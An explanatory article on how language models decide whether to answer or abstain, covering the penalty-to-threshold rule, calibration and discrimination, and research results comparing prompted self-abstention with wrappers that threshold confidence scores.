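# Letting a language model decide when to abstain, or applying a threshold to its confidence

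## The rule for answering or abstaining, and who applies it

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. When asked a factual question, a model may answer correctly, answer wrongly or abstain, usually with some form of "I don't know". A wrong answer, which researchers call a hallucination, often reads as fluently as a correct one, so people who use models for important work need a way to keep wrong answers rare.

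In self-abstention, the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer, and the model decides whether to answer. With an external threshold, software around the model, called a wrapper, collects each answer with a score for how likely it is to be correct, and releases the answer only if the score exceeds a set value. Both methods use the same decision rule, which predates language models and can be derived in one line of algebra.

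### From a penalty to a threshold

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

The instruction left open how sure the model had to be. A scoring rule settles that. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. Let q be the model's credence in its answer, meaning its degree of belief, as a probability, that the answer is correct. With probability q the answer earns 1 point and with probability 1 − q it loses L, so answering has an expected score of q − L(1 − q). Abstaining earns 0 for certain. Answering therefore pays when

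q − L(1 − q) > 0, that is, when q > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold t of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. Read the other way, L = t/(1 − t), and the penalty climbs steeply near the top: a threshold of 0.99 needs a penalty of 99. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, which is a slip, since 2 would give two thirds. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, have the correct 3.)

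In the birthday example, a model that has no information about the date and picks a day at random has a q of about 1/365. With no penalty, guessing is still better than abstaining, because a small chance of a point is better than none. A penalty of one hundredth of a point is enough to make abstaining the better choice. Plain accuracy, the usual way to grade a model, is the case L = 0, so it always favors guessing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten well-known benchmarks in their 2025 paper and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

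The rule comes from pattern recognition. C. K. Chow of IBM studied machines that sort patterns, such as printed characters, into classes and can set a doubtful one aside for a rescan or a human inspector. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), the best policy is to reject a pattern whenever the probability of its most likely class is below one minus a rejection threshold. That threshold is how much worse a rejection is than a correct reading, divided by how much worse an error is than a correct reading. With the payoffs above, an abstention is 1 worse than a correct answer and an error is 1 + L worse, so the rejection threshold is 1/(1 + L). One minus that is L/(1 + L), the same value as before. (Chow calls the rejection threshold t, which is 1 − t in the notation used here.) Wang, Zhou and colleagues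 (2026) derive the same cut-off for language models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, with λ in place of L.

Chow's proof takes the true probabilities as known. A language model comes with no such assurance, and much of the difficulty lies there.

### The same rule on other scales

An examiner can get the same behaviour without penalizing errors by giving t points for an abstention, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Answering has an expected score of q and abstaining a certain score of t, so answering is better when q > t, as before. Kalai and colleagues chose this version for their 2026 experiments because people find it easier to follow. If "I don't know" earns 75% credit, a guess is worthwhile only when it is more than 75% likely to be correct.

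The mean score U on the penalty scale is (S − t)/(1 − t), where S is the mean score on the abstention-reward scale. This conversion keeps a correct answer at 1, moves an abstention from t to 0, and moves a wrong answer from 0 to −t/(1 − t), which is −L. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a third scale, on which a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t.

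| Scale | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Conversion to U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error penalty (U) | 1 | 0 | −L | none needed |
| Abstention reward (S) | 1 | t | 0 | U = (S − t)/(1 − t) |
| Terven and colleagues (R) | 1 − t | 0 | −t | U = R/(1 − t) |

The conversion matters when comparing published numbers. At t = 0.75, a mean S of 0.70 looks good, but never answering (always-abstain) would have scored 0.75. On the U scale, the same result is −0.2 and always-abstain is 0, which makes the failure clear. The R scale has the opposite problem because it shrinks every score. At t = 0.85, a correct answer earns only 0.15, so a mean R of 0.03 is a U of 0.2. The conversion must also be done separately at each threshold, because U can't be recovered from an average of R or S over several thresholds.

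The two wordings are mathematically equivalent, so an agent who maximizes expected score will behave identically under either. A language model might not, so *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) includes prompts with both wordings of the 0.75 rule.

### Coverage and selective error

A mean score doesn't show how often a policy answers or how well it does when it answers. Two quantities from research on selective classification, in which a classifier may decline to classify, measure these separately. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines coverage as the share of cases the classifier accepts and selective risk as the average loss on those cases, an approach it takes from a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener. When every mistake counts the same, selective risk is the share of answers that are wrong, which *Calibrated Selective Classification*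 (2022) calls selective error.

The choice of measure can change which model looks better, as results from Kalai and colleagues in 2026 show. They ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, without mentioning any penalty for wrong answers. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the remaining 63.2%. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and left 2.6% unanswered. The accuracy of o4-mini is higher, but GPT-5-mini has a selective error of 57% against 79% for o4-mini, with a coverage of 36.8% against 97.4%. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini gets a U of −0.05 and o4-mini −0.56. Both are below the 0 that a model would get by always abstaining, although GPT-5-mini comes close.

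Note the two error figures for GPT-5-mini. It gave wrong answers to 21% of all questions, but 57% of the answers a user would actually have seen were wrong. Studies report both kinds of rate, and a reader has to check which one is on the page. Selective error is the one that bears on U, through a short identity:

U = coverage × (1 − selective error/(1 − t)).

A policy beats always abstaining only if its selective error stays below 1 − t. With a penalty of 9, fewer than one in ten of its answers can be wrong.

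### Why a penalty is not an error-rate target

If the probabilities are right, an operator who wants at most 10% errors can safely set t at 0.9. Chow proved that the error rate among accepted cases never exceeds the rejection threshold, which here is 1 − t. But the actual rate can be far below that bound, because a penalty sets a standard for each answer while the operator's target applies only to the average. A lower t may therefore also meet the target.

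Suppose a model has a 0.99 chance of being correct on each of 50 questions and a 0.8 chance on each of 20 others.

| Policy | Answers | Expected errors | Selective error | U at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only where q > 0.9 | 50 | 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.64 |
| Answer everything | 70 | 4.5 | 6.4% | 0.36 |

The rule at t = 0.9 leaves 20 questions unanswered. Answering all 70 would still keep the error rate comfortably below the 10% target, because the easy questions bring the average down. If the operator only cares about the target, abstaining therefore loses 20 answers, 16 of them probably correct. Abstaining is the better choice if each error really does lose nine points, since each of those answers would then have an expected score of 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1.

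Under a target error rate, whether to answer a question also depends on the other questions in the set. Without the 50 easy questions, the remaining 20 have an error rate of 20%, so a policy with a 10% target can't answer any of them. With the 50 easy questions and 60 harder ones, the policy can answer exactly 45 of the 60 (95 answers in total, with 9.5 expected errors), but nothing distinguishes those 45 from the other 15. Under a penalty of 9, the policy abstains on a question with q = 0.8 in all of these cases.

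Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, show that three models lead to the same kind of policy. Chow's model sets an explicit cost for rejecting, the second fixes a target selective risk and maximizes coverage, and the third fixes coverage and minimizes selective risk. In all three, the operator ranks the cases by their probability of error, accepts those below a cut-off and rejects those above it. Where many cases fall exactly on the cut-off, the operator accepts some of them at random (as with the 45 out of 60). Explicit costs determine the cut-off by themselves, whereas a cut-off set to meet a target depends on the whole distribution of questions, which the operator has to estimate from data.

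A target error rate can still be useful because, as Geifman and El-Yaniv point out, meaningful penalties for errors and abstentions are often hard to set. They give the example of an autopilot that may hand control back to the driver. Their algorithm uses a labelled sample to find a confidence cut-off that will meet a target error rate with high probability. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they set a target of at most 1% errors and used about 5,000 labelled images to choose the cut-off. The classifier then accepted 78.6% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong. The guarantee holds only while new cases come from the same source as the sample.

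### Two places to apply the rule

The rule compares the model's credence with a threshold. Either the model makes this comparison itself, or something outside the model applies the threshold to its confidence.

| | Self-abstention | External threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What goes into the model | The question, with the penalty or threshold | The question; the penalty can stay out of the prompt |
| What compares q with t | The model, out of sight | The wrapper, which compares a score with t |
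| What comes out | An answer or "I don't know" | The answer if its score exceeds t, otherwise "I don't know" |
| To change the penalty | Ask the model again | Reuse the stored answers and scores |

Terven and colleagues built both systems from Qwen3-14B. For one, they trained the model to read a threshold and reply with either a short answer or "IDK". For the other, they left the model unchanged, had it write a candidate answer to every question, and used a separate scoring step to decide which candidates to release. Wang and colleagues use a single system for both methods, recording whether a model answered under a stated penalty and then working out which decision the rule would have given from the confidence the same model reported.

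The entry "the model, out of sight" describes what ought to happen. A model could instead abstain because a question looks obscure, or because training made it cautious about certain topics, and the reply would read the same. With a wrapper, people can inspect the comparison, but the score may be a poor proxy for q. The score can be a number the model states or one that software computes from the model's output probabilities, among other sources.

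A model that sees one question at a time can follow a penalty for wrong answers, which applies to each question separately, but it cannot follow an error-rate target exactly, because the target also depends on questions it does not see. An operator with a labelled sample can set a wrapper's cut-off to suit either a penalty or a target.

### What makes a confidence score usable

A credence is the probability a model gives to a single answer. If a model's credence in the answer "George Eliot" to the question of who wrote *Middlemarch* is 0.97, then under the rule it should answer at a penalty of 9 but not at a penalty of 99. No one can observe a model's credence directly. Wang and colleagues use stated confidence as a substitute, and acknowledge that the model's "true" internal probability might differ from it and even fit the model's decisions better.

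Calibration, by contrast, is a property of many answers together. Kalai and colleagues explain it with an example from the statistician A. P. Dawid, in which it should rain on about 70% of the days when a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, if a model assigns a confidence of 0.8 to each of 100 answers, about 80 should be correct. The rule depends on calibration because if only 60 are correct, all 100 still pass a threshold of 0.75, and at the matching penalty of 3 points per wrong answer they score 60 − 3 × 40 = −60 points.

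Calibration is not enough to make a threshold useful. The score must also discriminate, meaning that correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. A model that is right on 60% of questions and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but it answers everything at a threshold of 0.5 and nothing at 0.75, because its score carries no information about which answers are wrong. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve, which Terven and colleagues describe as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. This model's answers all tie, so it gets 0.5, the level expected from random scores.

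The reverse case is a model that puts 0.99 on each correct answer and 0.95 on each wrong one. Its scores separate correct answers from wrong ones perfectly, but they are badly calibrated. A threshold of 0.9 lets every error through, while 0.97 would stop them all. An operator with some labelled answers can find that better threshold, or rescale the scores to match observed frequencies, without changing the model. Such rescaling doesn't help the model that puts 0.6 on everything. Under self-abstention, the operator can't adjust the comparison directly, and can only change the penalty or threshold in the prompt and check whether the model's answers shift.

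## How a model follows a stated penalty, and where it goes wrong

To follow a stated penalty, a model has to treat "I don't know" as an allowed reply, estimate the probability that its answer is correct, and compare that probability with the threshold. A penalty of 3, for example, sets the threshold at 0.75, so the model should abstain if its best answer has a 60% chance of being correct. It will answer instead if it doesn't treat abstaining as an option, if it estimates its chance of being correct at 90%, or if its estimate is about right but it ignores the threshold.

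The wrong answer looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. An extra line in the prompt may be enough to make abstention an option, while overconfidence calls for better confidence estimates. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Dongsun Moon lists much the same requirements and tests them with separate experiments.

### Two prompts for one rule

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if the test-taker can see how the examiner will score errors and abstentions. Examiners had traditionally applied error penalties only at the scoring stage, where a model could not take them into account. For a threshold of 0.75, an open-rubric question looks like this:

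> Which river flows through Tartu?
>
> [Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%. Abstention is scored at 75% correct.]

A prompt with point penalties can express the same rule:

> Which river flows through Tartu?
>
> [Correct: 1 point. Wrong: minus 3 points. "I don't know": 0 points.]

The open rubric gives the threshold directly. With point penalties, the model has to work out the threshold or weigh the expected gain against the expected loss. But the point version has the advantage of spelling out a reply the model can give, whereas the open rubric only uses the verb "abstain".

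A rubric can also forbid abstention. For t = 0, Kalai and colleagues instruct the model never to abstain and to make its best guess. GPT-5-mini left most SimpleQA questions unanswered without a rubric, but only 1.5% with this one. The share of correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 55.9. Fewer than one in ten of the additional answers were correct, so the model had mostly been right to abstain.

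That result concerns an instruction to answer every question, which a model can follow without estimating a probability. An intermediate threshold is harder to follow because it requires that estimate. The four frontier models in the same study abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored lower than a model that always abstains would.

### Making abstention an available reply

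Moon tested 12 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of its training. They come from four small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers publish the intermediate stages: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. For each model, Moon took the version trained on example replies, the version trained further on preferences between replies, and the final release. Half of the 1,000 short factual questions came from the trivia collection TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects. A larger language model graded every reply as correct, wrong or an abstention.

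Moon's format experiment used 500 of these questions and two versions of the prompt. One was the open rubric as Kalai and colleagues wrote it. The other added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." Moon tested each version with thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and also without any scoring rule. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the models abstained.

| Model | Extra line? | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
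|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 12 checkpoints | No | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| Mean of 12 checkpoints | Yes | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, final | No | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 |
| OLMo 3 7B, final | Yes | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | No | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | Yes | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised the mean abstention rate of the 12 checkpoints from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points without the line and by 0.8 points with it (95% confidence interval, 0.4 to 1.2), although a stricter threshold should raise abstention. When the prompt had no scoring rule, adding the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

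Without the line, the rate had plenty of room to rise and still didn't, so the limited room above 93% at t = 0.5 with the line may not fully explain the flat response. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, two of the study's eight additional models, also had room to abstain more with the line in place, but their rates rose by only about 3 points.

The extra line names the reply "I abstain" and forbids anything longer than an answer. Results with other wordings suggest that naming the reply matters more than limiting its length. A request to keep the reply to a few words lowered abstention to 9%, while a line that permitted "I don't know", with no threshold and no limit on length, produced 55% abstention. Stating the rule as point penalties gave 24%, and two paraphrases of the rule gave 35% and 10%. Every wording with a threshold set it at 0.75, so a model that followed the rule would have abstained equally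 often under each.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, answered 96% of PopQA questions when the prompt simply asked for an answer, but only 0.2% when the prompt also allowed "I don't know" for questions it truly couldn't answer. With the same permission, GPT-5 mini's answer rate fell from 97% to 29%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's fell from almost 100% to 70%. Neither prompt mentioned a penalty, so these changes cannot be a response to one.

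Abstentions aren't always obvious. Under the plain open rubric in Moon's study, models declined to answer in the first sentence of 12.7% of replies. In another 7.7%, they did not, but the grader judged that they never committed to an answer. Nearly all the abstentions from OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 were of this second kind. A program that searches for "I don't know" would count these evasive replies as answers.

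### Decisions that no fixed credence can explain

An abstention rate can stay flat as the threshold changes even when a model applies the threshold correctly. If the model's credences are all either below 0.5 or above 0.9, moving the threshold between those values should not change the rate. Moon therefore also checked individual questions. A model whose credence in an answer is 0.7 should answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at 0.75, 0.9 and every higher threshold. Whatever its credence, a model that abstains on a question at one threshold must also abstain at any stricter one.

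Under the plain open rubric, with five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, the checkpoints broke this requirement on 13.5% of questions on average. The share ranged from 1.4% for one version of OLMo 2 to 40.1% for the final OLMo 3. The result depends partly on the grading. When only abstentions declared in the first sentence counted, the three OLMo 3 checkpoints still broke the requirement on 32% to 54% of questions, but the others did so on at most 2.3%.

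These reversals rule out a model that compares a fixed credence with t, but they don't show exactly what happens instead. A stated threshold of 99% might change the model's credence by making a question look easier or harder. Small differences in wording can also change a close decision.

With the extra line, reversals were rare, at 0.2% to 7.6% of questions. The final OLMo 3 abstained on 483 of the 500 questions, and when it had to answer those 483, it was correct 32% of the time. The model may be applying the threshold correctly to very low credences. If so, the error is in its probabilities, since a recalibrated confidence score placed 46% of the checkpoints' answers above 0.5. But when Moon asked the final OLMo 3 how likely its answers were to be correct, it said 90% or more for 93% of them, which is evidence against this explanation.

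### Supplying the probability

To isolate the comparison, Moon told the model the probability that its answer was correct, using 50 questions. Each prompt showed a question, the model's earlier answer, the chance c that the answer was correct, and the open rubric. The stated chance c was 20%, 40%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% or 95%. The model replied with one letter to give the answer or another to abstain. Moon recorded the probability the model assigned to the letter for "give", averaged over both orders of the options.

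At c = 70%, the rule says to give the answer when t is 0.5 and to abstain when t is 0.9. At c = 40%, it says to abstain in both cases, and at 95% to answer in both. The responsiveness measure uses this difference. Write D(c) for the probability of giving the answer at t = 0.5 minus the probability of giving it at t = 0.9. Then

responsiveness = mean of D(c) over c = 60, 70, 80, 85 − mean of D(c) over c = 20, 40, 95.

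If a model follows the rule strictly, D is 1 at the four values of c where the threshold matters and 0 at the other three, so the model scores 1. A model that ignores the threshold scores 0. A model that abstains more by the same amount at every value of c when t rises also scores 0, because the subtraction removes any uniform increase.

The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037, and the highest, the final OLMo 3, reached 0.093. A low score can exaggerate the problem, because the measure also penalizes gradual responses. A model whose probability of answering crosses one half at exactly the right places could score only 0.22 if that probability rises gradually. Moon therefore also estimated each model's switching point, the stated chance at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain.

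| Final checkpoint | Switch point at t = 0.5 | At t = 0.75 | At t = 0.9 | Weight on the supplied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule-follower | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.52 |

OLMo 3's switch point moves in the right direction, but by only 0.13 instead of the required 0.40. Tulu 3 becomes slightly more likely to answer as the threshold rises. Its switch points are extrapolated, since the lowest stated chance was 20%. OLMo 2 barely reacts to the stated chance, so its switch points have no clear meaning.

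The last column compares the influence of the supplied probability with that of the model's own assessment, which Moon measured as P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave the two about equal weight. The supplied number may not have fully replaced their own estimates, in which case the experiment did not fully isolate their ability to compare a probability with a threshold. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the supplied number and still made little use of the threshold, so its result is the clearest evidence of a model failing to compare them.

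When Moon removed the question and the answer, and told the model only that it had a candidate answer in a quiz, mean responsiveness rose from 0.037 to 0.182. For the Tulu 3 checkpoints, it rose from 0.03–0.05 to 0.30–0.51. These models can therefore do at least part of the comparison in the abstract, but they lose most of that ability when given a real question.

Larger models did better. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 with a question present and Phi-4 scored 0.31, although Moon used only 20 questions for each. Both models responded to a probability in the prompt, but they hardly adjusted their decisions about their own answers. In the abstention table, their rates moved by about 3 points when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9.

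The models abstained far more often than their stated confidence would predict. Qwen3-14B reported at least 90% confidence in 87% of its answers. If it had compared those numbers with a threshold of 0.5, it would have abstained on at most 13% of questions, but with the extra line it abstained on 63%. Phi-4 reported at least 90% confidence in 95% of its answers and abstained on 38%. Either the models compared the threshold with some other, much lower estimate, or they made no comparison.

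### Splitting the task into separate calls

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, try to improve the decision by having the model answer the question, estimate its confidence in the answer, and use expected values to decide whether to submit it, all as separate steps. Their multiple-choice questions have four options, so a blind guess is correct a quarter of the time, and a model should answer every question when the threshold is below 0.25.

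The first experiment tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Under the most extreme payoffs, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never help. The models still answered most questions, refusing only 6% to 42%. When a correct answer earned 4 or 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, the models should never have refused, but they refused 3% to 6% of questions.

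To test whether the models could handle expected values, Wu and colleagues replaced the science questions with a gamble. The model could open one of four identical boxes, one of which held a prize, or decline to play. When they could lose a point but win nothing, the models now declined 93% to 99% of the time. The researchers also read 100 of the models' written explanations from each task. The models reasoned with expected values in 95 of the explanations about boxes but in only 4 of those about science questions, though the calculations in those 4 were all correct.

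In one of the other 96, a model put its confidence at 0.95, with 1 point to gain and 8 to lose, and concluded that the potential loss outweighed the gain. But answering had an expected score of 0.95 − 8 × 0.05 = 0.55. The model had an estimate but did not compare it with the stakes. The boxes alone would not have shown this, because they both remove the science and make the probability obvious. The written explanations are stronger evidence that the models often skip the comparison.

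Wu and colleagues then compared four ways of prompting six models. The first prompt mentioned no penalty and offered no option to refuse. The second stated the payoffs and let the model decide whether to answer. The third, a stepwise prompt, asked for an answer, a confidence estimate and a decision in a single reply. The fourth method, prompt chaining, used a program to make three separate calls. The program asked the model for an answer, then asked how likely that answer was to be correct, and finally gave it the answer, the confidence estimate and the payoffs and asked for a decision.

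The table gives the average U of the six models at a penalty of 8, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.89.

| Question set | No penalty stated | Penalty stated | Three steps in one prompt | Three separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.39 | 0.01 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | −0.62 | −0.57 | −0.60 | −0.16 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | −3.66 | −3.47 | −3.43 | −1.31 |

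Stating the penalty helped a little. Listing the steps in one prompt was no better on average than stating the penalty alone. Running the steps in separate calls helped a lot, but the average score was still clearly below that of always abstaining on two of the three sets.

When a score is far below zero, abstaining more often will improve it even if the model skips questions at random. This may explain part of the gain on GPQA, but it can't explain why GPT-4o's score on MedQA rose from 0.16 with the penalty stated to 0.48 with separate calls. Random abstention pulls a positive score down towards zero, so GPT-4o must have become better at choosing which answers to withhold.

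The separate calls also caused unwanted caution. When a correct answer earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 1, the best policy was to answer every question. GPT-4o mini's score on GPQA, as a share of the maximum, was 0.25 with the plain prompt and 0.12 with separate calls, because it declined questions on which even a blind guess would have gained points on average.

Wu and colleagues report that separate calls also generally improved accuracy and calibration, except for calibration on MedQA, so the gain doesn't come from the comparison alone. Within the chain, the model's confidence matched its accuracy less well when the program passed along the model's reasoning with its answer than when it passed along only the letter. Passing along only the letter also gave the better final score in 10 of 12 comparisons.

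GPT-4o's results on GPQA show how much the score depends on the model's confidence estimates. With separate calls, it scored −0.05 at a penalty of 8 but −1.12 at a penalty of 4, although the smaller penalty should be easier to handle. This would happen if many of its estimates fell between 0.80, the threshold for a penalty of 4, and 0.89, the threshold for a penalty of 8. The model would then submit those answers at the lower threshold and withhold them at the higher one. Its losses at the lower threshold suggest that the estimates were much too high.

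o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models from January 2025 that reason at length before replying, had the same difficulty. On GPQA with a penalty of 8, they scored −1.74 and −1.41 when told the penalty, and −0.52 and −0.23 with separate calls.

### Asking for confidence and rewarding abstention

In I-CALM, Zong and colleagues use a single prompt that gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". The prompt also asks for a confidence between 0 and 1, and includes five general principles about truthfulness, humility, evidence, responsibility and clarity. If q is the probability that the answer is correct, answering has an expected score of q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. This is higher than the 0.4 for abstaining when q is above 0.7. The prompt doesn't state this threshold, so the model has to work it out.

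After each abstention, the model has to give its best guess. This lets the researchers count how many abstentions prevented an error and how many withheld a correct answer. Their main measure, J, is the share of would-be errors the model abstains on minus the share of would-be correct answers it abstains on. Perfect abstention gives a J of 1, and abstention unrelated to correctness gives 0.

They then removed one component at a time, testing GPT-5 mini on PopQA with minimal reasoning effort. The last column below gives the score under the payoffs announced in the full prompt, calculated from the published coverage and error rates and rescaled to U.

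| Prompt | Coverage | Selective error | J | U at t = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.44 | −0.10 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Without confidence | 25% | 26% | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Without principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 | −0.27 |

The full prompt has the highest J, and Zong and colleagues conclude that each component helps the model abstain on the right questions. They say the version without confidence abstains too much, but under the announced payoffs it is the only version in the table that scores better than always abstaining. With the full prompt, the model still answers too often, since a threshold of 0.7 requires a selective error below 30%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B also score below zero with the full prompt, at about −0.05 and −0.32. I-CALM improves the models' choice of which questions to answer, but it doesn't make them follow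 the stated payoffs.

The effect of asking for confidence is hard to attribute to one step. Zong and colleagues see the number as a self-assessment that keeps the model from abstaining indiscriminately, which would mean it helps with estimation. But the reply format puts the confidence after the answer and leaves it blank if the model first says "I don't know", so the model has already decided whether to abstain by the time it writes a number. Alternatively, the confidence field may give the model a second way to express doubt, making it less likely to abstain.

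Runs with extreme payoffs, again with GPT-5 mini, provide the strongest evidence about the comparison. The first row matches the version without the principles.

| Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Answering pays when q is above | Would-be errors withheld | Would-be correct answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 48% | 90% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.014 | 40% | 94% |
| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 0.994 | 47% | 91% |
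| 1 | −1 | 40 | never | 78% | 68% |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 raises the threshold for answering from 0.70 to 0.994, but the model's behavior hardly changes. Raising the reward for a correct answer to 100 makes almost any guess worthwhile, yet the model still abstains on 40% of the questions it would get wrong. Only a reward of 40 for abstaining has a large effect, and even then the model answers two thirds of the questions it would get right, when it should answer none.

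The open rubric also rewards abstention, and in Moon's experiments a larger reward made almost no difference. Moon suggests that the two findings are consistent if models respond mainly to whether abstention earns anything, and much less to how much it earns. If so, the reward works mainly by making abstention an acceptable reply. The last row of the table shows that an extreme amount can matter, but not in the way the rule requires.

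### From separate calls to a wrapper

These designs differ in how much of the decision they leave to the call that answers the question. I-CALM leaves all of it to that call, which answers or abstains in a single reply. In the three-call chain, the prompt for the answer omits the penalty, and a later call to the same model uses the answer and a confidence figure to decide whether to abstain. The program could just as well compare the figure with t, which would make the chain a wrapper that applies an external threshold to verbalized confidence.

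As a baseline for I-CALM, Zong and colleagues asked each model for answers and confidence figures without mentioning payoffs or principles. They then ranked the answers by confidence and released as many of the top-ranked ones as that model had given under I-CALM. On PopQA, the baseline had a higher J for GPT-5 mini, at 0.48 against 0.44. I-CALM had a higher J for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.38 against 0.33, and a much higher one for Llama 3 8B, at 0.49 against 0.28.

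In 96 of the 100 explanations that Wu and colleagues read, the models skipped the calculation. Code that compares a confidence score with a threshold will not skip it, but it cannot improve a poor score.

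## How a wrapper applies a threshold to confidence scores

A wrapper has to score an answer to every question, so it first prompts the model with an instruction not to abstain. It then gets a confidence score for the answer, converts the score into a probability, and compares that probability with the threshold t.

Suppose the model is asked who wrote *Middlemarch* and answers "George Eliot" with a score of 0.93. On earlier questions with known answers, the model was right 81% of the time when its score was about 0.93, so the wrapper converts 0.93 into 0.81. It releases the answer at a penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) and withholds it at a penalty of 9 (t = 0.9). The answer and score stay fixed, so raising t can only remove answers. This prevents the reversals that models produced when they applied the threshold themselves.

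A model instructed to answer every question doesn't always do so. When Moon built a wrapper for the final OLMo 3 7B, 28 of the 3,000 replies to the labelled questions were abstentions and another 432 hit the length limit, which left 2,540 answers for calibration.

### Where the score comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and computes a probability for every token it could write next. The probabilities of the tokens in the answer provide a score at almost no extra cost. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, average their logarithms over the m tokens of the answer:

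s = (1/m) × [log p(token 1) + … + log p(token m)],

where each probability depends on the question and the tokens before it. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, their product is 0.68, but the average corresponds to 0.88 per token. Averaging keeps a long answer from scoring low just because it has more tokens.

This score separated correct from wrong answers with an area under the ROC curve of 0.73 to 0.86 in six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It can't flag wrong answers that the model gives a high probability, and these made up 36% of all items.

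The score may be much less useful for models that reason at length before answering. Moon found an area of 0.45 for OLMo 3 Think on 100 questions, no better than chance, and 0.89 for the base model's direct answers to the same questions. A likely reason is that the reasoning model settles on an answer before writing it out, so it gives the final tokens a probability close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong.

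Token probabilities also depend on wording. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, but a model divides its probability between them. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, point out this problem and introduce P(True), which avoids it by asking the model to judge a finished answer. Moon's version shows the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and offers "A. True" and "B. False". The score comes from the logits of the two letters, which are the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities:

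P(True) = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z = logit of the "True" letter − logit of the "False" letter.

A difference of 1.4 gives a score of 0.80. Models can be biased toward the first option or a particular letter, so Moon asks again with the options swapped and averages the two scores. If the second difference is 0.6, the second score is 0.65 and the final score is about 0.72.

The formula ignores every token except the two letters, so it can return a fairly high score even when the model was about to write something else. One intermediate checkpoint of SmolLM3 gave the two letters together less than half of its probability on every question. A wrapper should check how much probability the two letters receive before using the score.

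In tests on Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was better calibrated when the prompt included worked examples. It also improved when the model was given several of its own sampled answers before judging one of them. Models still have difficulty judging their own answers because they tend to rate them as plausible.

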